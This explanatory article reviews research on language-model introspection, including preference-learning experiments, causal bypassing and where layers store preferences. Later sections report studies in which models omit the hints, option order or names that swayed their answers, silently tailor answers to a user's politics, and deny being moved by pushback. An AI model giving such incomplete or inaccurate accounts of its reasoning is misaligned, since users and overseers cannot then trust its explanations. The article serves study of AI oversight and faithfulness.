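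### One hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett and colleagues used 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the characters, the kinds of choice and five cues for each, and the researchers lightly edited these proposals. The researchers drew the weights on the cues at random.

One prompt told the model to imagine being Jason Bourne and choose between two central vacuum systems. System A had a 45-foot hose and 597 air watts of suction, while system B had a 31-foot hose and 926 air watts. They also differed in noise, capacity and filtration. Suppose Bourne's weights are 100 for hose length, 40 for suction and zero for the rest, and that hoses range from 25 to 50 feet and suction from 400 to 1,000 air watts. The longer hose gives A a lead of 100 × 14/25 = 56 points, and B's stronger suction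 offsets only 40 × 329/600 = about 22 of them. The correct answer is then A, although many buyers would prefer B.

Each training example contained only a prompt like this and the letter of the correct option. There were 5,000 examples, 50 for each of 100 characters, and the training went through them three times. To choose well between new options, a model had to learn each character's five weights from 50 one-letter answers.

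The characters helped keep the kinds of choice distinct. They also avoided a conflict with earlier training, since companies may have trained their models to deny having preferences of their own.

### What the models learned and what they reported

In the first experiment, the researchers estimated each model's weights from new choices and, in separate contexts, asked the model to report them. In the second, they fine-tuned the models further on correct reports of the weights for 50 characters, then tested the models' reports for characters left out of this training. The feedback studies in people had not included this kind of test.

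The third experiment used 100 new characters and new kinds of choice. No training example mentioned them, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers tested the models' reports of these untaught preferences before and after training the models on correct reports for all 100 original characters.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
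|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Stated and estimated weights, taught preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Stated and estimated weights, untaught preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models learned to choose largely according to their assigned weights, and they could report those weights moderately well without being trained to. Versions without the preference training scored close to zero, so general knowledge doesn't explain the result.

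This control was necessary even though the assigned weights were random, because the models did not learn them perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that common sense shifted some of the learned weights towards ordinary tastes, such as a liking for larger condos. A model that reported only ordinary tastes could then score above zero. With a correlation of 0.84 between assigned and estimated weights, a report with no information about the assigned weights could score at most √(1 − 0.84²), or 0.54, the same as GPT-4o's score. The actual limit must be lower, because some of the mismatch comes from estimating five weights from 50 choices. After training on correct reports, both models scored well above what ordinary tastes could explain.

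The scores are less informative about whether the models knew the sizes of their weights. Even after training on correct reports, the models scored only about as well as a judge who knows the signs and picks the sizes at random (0.75). Plunkett and colleagues describe the reports as quantitative, and they may be right, but a model that knew only the sign of each weight, such as whether Macbeth likes high or low ceilings, could produce similar correlations.

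### Whose preferences the reports describe

A model that has learned which condos Macbeth picks may have learned a fact about Macbeth, much as it knows that he is Scottish. Its report would then describe a character, and even an accurate report of that kind is not obviously self-knowledge. The prompt asked how heavily the model had weighted each cue, but it also told the model to imagine being someone else.

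Plunkett and colleagues later ran similar experiments without characters, telling the model how to make its own choices, and found similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on fictional names. But a model could learn "I like low ceilings" the same way it learned "Macbeth likes low ceilings", and repeat either sentence without drawing on whatever determines its choices.

Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), call this problem *causal bypassing*. Researchers who change a model's preferences and then find that its reports have changed would like to conclude that the reports depend on the preferences:

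training → preference → report

But the training may have produced the preference and the report separately:

training → preference

training → stored description → report

The report is accurate in both cases. The difference would appear if the preference changed but the description stayed the same. In Morris and Plunkett's example, a model trained to take risks also acquires the belief "I am risk-seeking", and it would keep describing itself that way even if it stopped preferring risk.

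The same thing can happen without fine-tuning. If a researcher puts a hint in a prompt and the model both uses and mentions it, the model may be mentioning the hint simply because it is in the prompt, and might have done so even if the hint had not affected the answer. Similarly, if a researcher adds the concept of bread to a model's internal activity and the model says it is thinking about bread, the added concept may simply have made the word "bread" more likely.

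*Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* shows how simple the mechanism could be for risk preferences. It describes training Gemma 3 12B on choices such as whether to post a meme that will certainly get 100 likes or one that will get either 1,000 or none. Training a single layer in the middle of the network worked almost as well as training every layer, and amounted to adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Such a pattern could make the model choose risky options and be more inclined to talk about risk. One fixed pattern could hardly explain the results for 100 characters, because each character needs five different weights.

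Morris and Plunkett care about the distinction because a stored description may be wrong in situations unlike those in the training. No training can supply a correct description for every situation. A report that depends on the preference in use is more likely to stay accurate in new situations.

Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that seemed to avoid the problem, which asked Claude whether anyone had added a concept to its internal activity. It is not obvious how adding the concept of capital letters could make a model say that someone has interfered with it, unless the model notices the interference. They later conceded that even this experiment might not avoid the problem. The ability is also not common. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that none of eight open models could tell better than chance whether their internal activity had changed, although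 the information was there and a model trained to report it did so almost perfectly.

### Better reports or better guesses

Testing untaught preferences avoids part of the bypassing problem. No training instilled Jean Valjean's taste in cereals, so training could not have stored a description of it as a side effect. The reports still became much more accurate, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.70.

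But these preferences were not random, so the models could again have been guessing. A model's ideas about Jean Valjean could guide both its choices and its reports, and the extra training might only have taught it to express those ideas better. That training could have taught the models how to use the scale, but not what people usually prefer, because the weights in the training examples were random.

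On the scale from −100 to 100, a preference for low prices requires a negative number, but many people would give price a high positive one to say that it matters a lot to them. If a model gets the sign wrong in this way for a random share *f* of the cues, and its weights are balanced around zero, its correlation is multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. GPT-4o's whole gain, from 0.46 to 0.71, could therefore come from correcting the signs of about 18% of the cues, and GPT-4o-mini's from correcting about 21%. Fairly few sign errors would be enough to explain the gains, though this calculation doesn't show that the models made any.

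The objection that the model only learned to use the scale would be less serious for the taught preferences. A model can't reliably get the sign of a random weight right unless it has some information about that weight. The gain from 0.54 to 0.74 therefore suggests that GPT-4o had information about its preferences that it had not been expressing.

Accurate reports of taught preferences are good evidence that the model isn't guessing, but it could be reciting a stored description. Untaught preferences provide good evidence against recitation, though the model could be guessing. Comparing each model's reports of its untaught preferences with the other model's choices would help show how much was guessing.

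Two studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that this sort of training can do more than improve guesses. Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe the internal workings of a target model in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). A model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it. The researchers kept the target fixed while training the explainer, so the model learned to explain an earlier version of itself.

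In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to explain, whereas imitation alone should have produced the opposite result. The effect appeared only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the models' own behaviour as that behaviour shifted.

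Training can also help where nobody has written correct reports for the model in question. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues gave copies of a model different hidden behaviours, such as downplaying medical problems, then trained one add-on across all the copies to make them state those behaviours. The add-on could be useful to an auditor even if it only retrieves stored descriptions, as long as they are accurate.

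### Choices come before accurate reports

Outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's internal workings, so Atkinson, Plunkett and colleagues repeated the first experiment with open models. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. The training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.

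Before the models were trained on random preferences, all but the smallest could report their weights better than chance, and larger models did better. The researchers think common sense guided both the choices and the reports. After the training, all five models had learned to follow their assigned preferences closely, with correlations of about 0.9 between assigned and estimated weights, but their reports matched their choices less well. Only the largest model began to regain its original accuracy in reporting.

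The researchers then adjusted the training settings for the 32-billion-parameter model and saved copies at different stages. After 1,000 steps, or about 32,000 example choices, the correlation between the estimated and assigned weights was 0.82, but the correlation between the stated and estimated weights was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had improved much more than the choices, although none of the training examples contained a report.

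These scores average the correlations within each character, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 weights, so the 0.83 doesn't show that Qwen3 knew its weights better than GPT-4o did. Each stated weight was also an average of 24 reports. As with GPT-4o, a model that knew only the signs of its weights could reach a correlation this high.

Testing only the early copy's choices would not reveal that its reports were poor. But when the researchers let the model reason before answering, its self-insight stayed comparatively high throughout training, perhaps because it could infer how it weights its inputs from imagined choices. They checked this in only one training run, and the result applies only to reasoning at test time, because training did not include reasoning.

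Gemma 4, another family of open models, did not show the same delay. In 15 runs with different settings on two sizes of model, accurate reports either appeared at the same time as good choices or did not appear at all. They appeared only in the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters. The delay may therefore be specific to Qwen3 or to how the researchers trained it. In both families, models could make good choices without reporting accurately how they made them.

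The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their stated weights were clearly negatively correlated with their estimated weights. If their reports had been unrelated to their random preferences, the correlation would have been about zero. These two models tended to report the reverse of their preferences, so a model trained to favour quiet hotels might report favouring noisy ones. Some information about the preferences must therefore have reached the reports, but with the direction wrong. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation.

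### Where the preferences are stored

A language model processes text through a series of *layers*, each working on the output of the one before. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version has 64 layers, and the adapter makes small changes at every one. Atkinson and colleagues wanted to know which changes carried the preferences.

The researchers removed the adapter's changes one layer at a time, starting from the first layer, until none were left. They also did this starting from the last layer. After each removal, they measured how well the choices and the reports still matched the assigned weights. They took the layer at which half of the change in that match had occurred as a rough location for the preferences. This layer was five or six layers earlier in the copy that reported accurately than in the copy that did not.

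The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough in the network. If certain middle layers turn information into statements, a preference that enters after them can still change the answer from B to A, but those layers can't put it into words. The removal experiment fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because the two copies also differ in how much training they had.

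In a second experiment, the researchers trained new adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately after training on all 40. With 10 or more layers trained, the model still learned to choose well, reaching a correlation of at least 0.75. With 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much more accurate than when later layers were trained too.

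A smaller adapter has fewer parameters to train, which might have caused the improvement. So the researchers also did the reverse, keeping the early layers fixed and training only the later ones. Self-insight was about zero when they fixed the first 20 or more layers, and negative when they fixed the first 5, 10 or 15. The improvement therefore depended on which layers were trained, not just on how many.

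This may partly explain the reversed reports. When later layers could change, the 14-billion-parameter model also tended to report the opposite of its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that this model stored one version of a preference in early layers, which led to accurate reports, and another in later layers, which did not. The smaller models may have had only the later version. Atkinson and colleagues do not explain why that version would reverse the reports, or why longer training moved the preferences to earlier layers in the largest Qwen3 model.

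### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

If a report depends on the preference that guides the choice, reporting and choosing should rely on some of the same parts of the network. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with characters that neither copy of the 32-billion-parameter model had seen. For each character, they added a very small new adapter to the early copy and another to the late copy, and trained both on the same choices. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late copy reported accurately, with self-insight above 0.9 for that model and below 0.3 for the other.

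They then turned each small adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's choices. They did the same for the numbers in its reports. This gave two long lists of contributions, which they compared using *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (sum of *c* × *r* over all parts) ÷ (√(sum of *c*²) × √(sum of *r*²))

Here *c* is a part's contribution to the choice and *r* is its contribution to the report. Suppose an adapter's three parts contributed 4, 3 and 0 to the choice. If they contributed 3, 4 and 0 to the report, the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If they contributed 0, 0 and 5 to the report, the similarity would be zero, because the only part that contributed to the report contributed nothing to the choice.

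The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both the choices and the reports. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to the reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices. A repeat with ten pairs that had not gone through the selection gave a similar difference of 0.21.

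The contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested the blocks of each adapter directly. They ranked the blocks by their contribution to one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer blocks than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Even blocks chosen at random recovered more of the effect in accurate reporters than in inaccurate ones.

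This weakens the bypassing objection. If a model used unrelated records to choose and to describe itself, the parts that mattered for its reports would not do so much to restore its choices. But a shared record doesn't mean that the model observes itself choosing. It may store "Gregor Samsa wants a quiet washing machine" once and use that record both to choose and to answer questions about its choices. Its reports would then at least change along with its choices if the record changed.

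### Why a high score can't certify one model

All the accurate reporters in the comparison were built on the late copy of Qwen3 and all the inaccurate ones on the early copy. The 32 pairs therefore come from only two underlying models, which differ by 2,000 steps of training. Some other effect of that training could have raised the similarity.

Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the 100 original characters within the early copy alone. Its reports were poor on average, but much better for some characters than for others. Similarity was slightly higher for the characters it described well (correlation 0.197, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). If this estimate is right, similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in self-insight between characters, which is far too little to show which of the model's reports to trust.

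The two groups' scores overlap. The standard deviation was 0.26 for the accurate reporters and 0.10 for the inaccurate ones. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.21, halfway between the averages, would reject about 31% of accurate reporters and accept about 10% of inaccurate ones. If an auditor tested 1,000 models, of which 100 were accurate reporters, about 69 accurate reporters and 87 inaccurate ones would pass, so most of the models that passed would be inaccurate reporters.

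A cutoff of 0.4 would exclude nearly all the inaccurate models but also about 59% of the accurate ones. This fits the researchers' view that high similarity is good evidence that a report is accurate, while low similarity is only weak evidence that it isn't. But 32 models in each group are too few to estimate how often an inaccurate model would score very high. An accurate model with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices.

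The measure also doesn't depend on the report's content. Atkinson and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an auditor could apply it to a report in an unfamiliar language or format. But high similarity therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate report. A model that used the same parts for both tasks but reversed every sign in its report could score as high as one that reported the signs correctly.

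## Influences missing from the list of cues

A policy-capturing test covers only the cues on the researcher's list. Suppose a model's choices between flats follow coefficients of 5 for cheapness, 3 for light and 2 for quiet, but coming first in the prompt also adds 2.5 to a flat's total. Position then matters more than the difference between the noisiest flat and the quietest. In the first table of flats, this model would pick A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 6% of the time when B does. Researchers usually show each pair in both orders so that position cancels out, and their estimates would still come to about 50, 30 and 20. If the model reports those numbers, it gets a perfect score without being asked about position.

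The list also helps the judge by suggesting what might matter. Someone who sees "noise" on it doesn't have to think of noise unaided. If every item on the list is a real influence, a judge who claims to use all of them is never wrong. Besides position, researchers tend to leave off influences such as a suggested answer, the wording of a case and an applicant's name.

### What models leave out of their explanations

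Turpin and colleagues drew attention to these omissions in 2023. In one of their tests, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was the first option. This influenced the models' answers to new questions, but the models didn't mention it in their step-by-step explanations. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the test with newer models. Models trained to reason were more likely than the others to mention a mark next to the correct answers, but they also rarely mentioned the order of the options.

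The same researchers found that models' explanations often cited the background of a photograph as a cue for telling water birds from land birds. None cited a person's gender as a cue for judging whether their hair was blond, although many mentioned gender. The researchers suggest that models report an influence when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, the explanations depend partly on what seems like a plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson argued people's explanations do.

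Many later studies use planted hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints more, it acknowledged doing so in under 2% of cases.

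Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint and found that they acknowledged the hints at an average rate of 69.7%. They acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own in 35.5% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer from a stolen key in 79.4%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

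The 53.9% figure also depends on the scoring method. It comes from a judge model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "professor said", gave 97.3%. Models therefore mention an opinion much more often than they describe it as affecting their answer. Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that had changed to match a hint. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in the answer but not in the reasoning in 0.5%.

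Young's study offers little evidence about position. One of the six hints moved the target answer to first place, but the models switched to it in only 186 of 5,976 cases, and Young left these out of the scoring. *Tampered ML* (2026) provides a better example. Models chose between a sound research design and a version with a planted flaw, shown in both orders, and often picked the sound one in only one of them. In the order where Claude Opus 4.6 was right, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time. The explanation was true, but it left out that the model would have chosen differently if the order had been reversed.

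### Preferences that a model picks up along the way

A model that works as an assistant also reads emails, notes and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of a cue affects what 15 open models write in their reasoning. In one scenario, a user asked about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also saw either an explicit summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails, from which it had to infer them. This text appeared in the user's message or in a *tool result*, the text a model gets back when it looks something up.

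Among answers that favoured the user's side, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference alone didn't count. Such statements were more common in all 15 models for explicit cues than for implicit ones, and for cues in user messages than for the same text in tool results. The gap between messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

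Some of these answers may have matched the cue by coincidence. Cues for both sides appeared equally often, so a model that ignored them and took a side would match about half the time. Answers matched explicit cues in messages 58% of the time and implicit cues in tool results 43% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had no firm position without the cue. But if cues in tool results have less influence, a larger share of those matches will be coincidences, and the model's reasoning in those cases will rightly not mention tailoring. OLMo, which had the largest gap, also followed unusually few cues in tool results.

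Telling the models to state how each source had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. The difference between how often they silently followed cues in user messages and in tool results shrank for seven models and grew for four. In four of the seven where it shrank, the main reason was that the models silently followed more of the cues in user messages.

### Names, religion and tone

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that language models leave unmentioned when they make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed features that might affect the decision. The researchers then made two versions of each application, differing in one feature, and compared seven models' decisions on them. In the hiring task, changes to names, pronouns or affiliations that signalled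 gender or race shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the models often did not cite these signals. Two Gemma models also approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. Decisions can also change by chance, so religion may not have caused all of these changes. The reported effect and p-value imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If religion only ever helped these applicants, the 130 changes against them had other causes, and so did a similar number in their favour. That leaves about 90 changes, or a quarter of the 350, attributable to religion. A model that cited religion only when it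 made the difference would have done so in about 25% of cases, so 12.4% is too low, but by much less than if religion had caused every change.

### Silence and denial

A model that doesn't mention an influence may still be able to report it. When explaining its choice of flat, it may leave out that the flat was listed first, as a tenant might, because the user wants to hear about the flats themselves. The studies of hints and applications mostly examine what models say unprompted. Only a direct question can show whether they could say more, though people can answer such questions wrongly too. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings but, when asked, denied that position had mattered.

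Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned models more directly in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and planted in the models' reasoning a reason to leave out Einstein. Then they asked why Einstein was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies. When the reason was milder, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, the rates were 14.2% for Qwen3-8B, 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70.9% for Qwen3-235B.

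The models disclosed the milder reasons much more often than the hateful ones, which shows that they can sometimes report an influence when asked. The low rates for the hateful reasons may therefore reflect reluctance more than ignorance. But "Why?" is an open-ended question that doesn't name the influence or ask how much it counted.

Naming the influence in the question can bias the answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that models asked how often they would give in to a user's pushback almost always denied that they would. Across harmful behaviours, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. A model asked "Did the order affect your choice?" may therefore answer "no" because of this tendency, or "yes" only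 because the question suggested it.

### A test with position and a decoy

Researchers can address this by treating position as one more cue and adding a *decoy*, a feature that should have no effect. If the flats vary in cheapness, light and quiet, for example, the decoy could be whether a listing's reference number is odd or even.

The researcher writes 200 pairs of flats and gives one flat in each pair an even number and the other an odd one. Each pair appears in both orders, and with the numbers both ways round, which makes 800 choices, each in a fresh context. The model answers with a street name, assigned at random, so that a preference for the letter A can't look like a preference for the first flat. The equation is the earlier logistic regression for choices between flats, with one more term for the decoy:

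log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*e*

The decoy term *e* is 1 if the first flat has the even number and −1 if the second does, so *b*₄ is the effect of an even number. As before, *b*₀ is the effect of coming first.

For the model at the start of this section, the estimates should be close to 5 for cheapness, 3 for light, 2 for quiet, 2.5 for position and 0 for the decoy. As shares of 100, these weights are 40, 24, 16, 20 and 0. With 800 choices, the decoy's coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.12, or one point out of 100. The researcher could therefore confirm that the decoy has little or no effect and easily distinguish it from position.

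The researcher asks the questions in separate contexts that contain no choices. In some, the researcher asks what would influence the model's decision without providing a list, to see whether the model mentions position unprompted. In others, the model divides 100 points among the five items, which appear in random order with their ranges. The researcher tells the model that some items may have no effect, then asks whether it favours the first flat or the second.

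| Stated weights (cheapness, light, quiet, position, decoy) | Correlation over the three ordinary cues | Correlation over all five items | Position minus decoy (correct value: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 35, 21, 14, 15, 15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40, 24, 16, 20, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 |

A test limited to the ordinary cues would give all three reports a perfect score. The first report denies both unlikely influences and the second accepts both, so neither distinguishes position from the decoy. Both still have correlations of about 0.85 over all five items, so the researcher needs to look at the last column separately.

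Even the third report could come from common knowledge, because a model may have read that language models tend to favour the first option. The researcher should therefore ask the same question about AI models in general, and compare models with different position effects. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found such differences when models chose among eight products in two rows of four. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. A better control would be to fine-tune a model to favour the first option for some randomly chosen kinds of choice and the last option for the others.

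The test is also uninformative if position has no effect, because a model that denies every unlikely influence will then be right. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters but almost none in models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect in *Tampered ML* suggests that position bias also depends on the task, so the researcher should measure it before asking the model for any weights.

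Researchers can add a suggested answer or an applicant's name to the equation in the same way, each with its own decoy. But someone has to think of an influence before anyone can test it. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even their automated search misses any influence the proposing model doesn't list.

Researchers have run several parts of this test on models. Allouah and colleagues varied position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" independently, and estimated all their effects from about 3,900 choices per model. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top roughly offset a doubling of its price, and telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The models also explained each choice, but the main analysis doesn't compare those explanations with the estimates. Freedman and Toni included irrelevant cues and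 checked whether models named them, and *Worth the Weight* collected a stated weight for every ordinary cue. None of these studies asked a model to weight a list of cues that included both position and a decoy, then compared its stated weight for position with the estimated effect.
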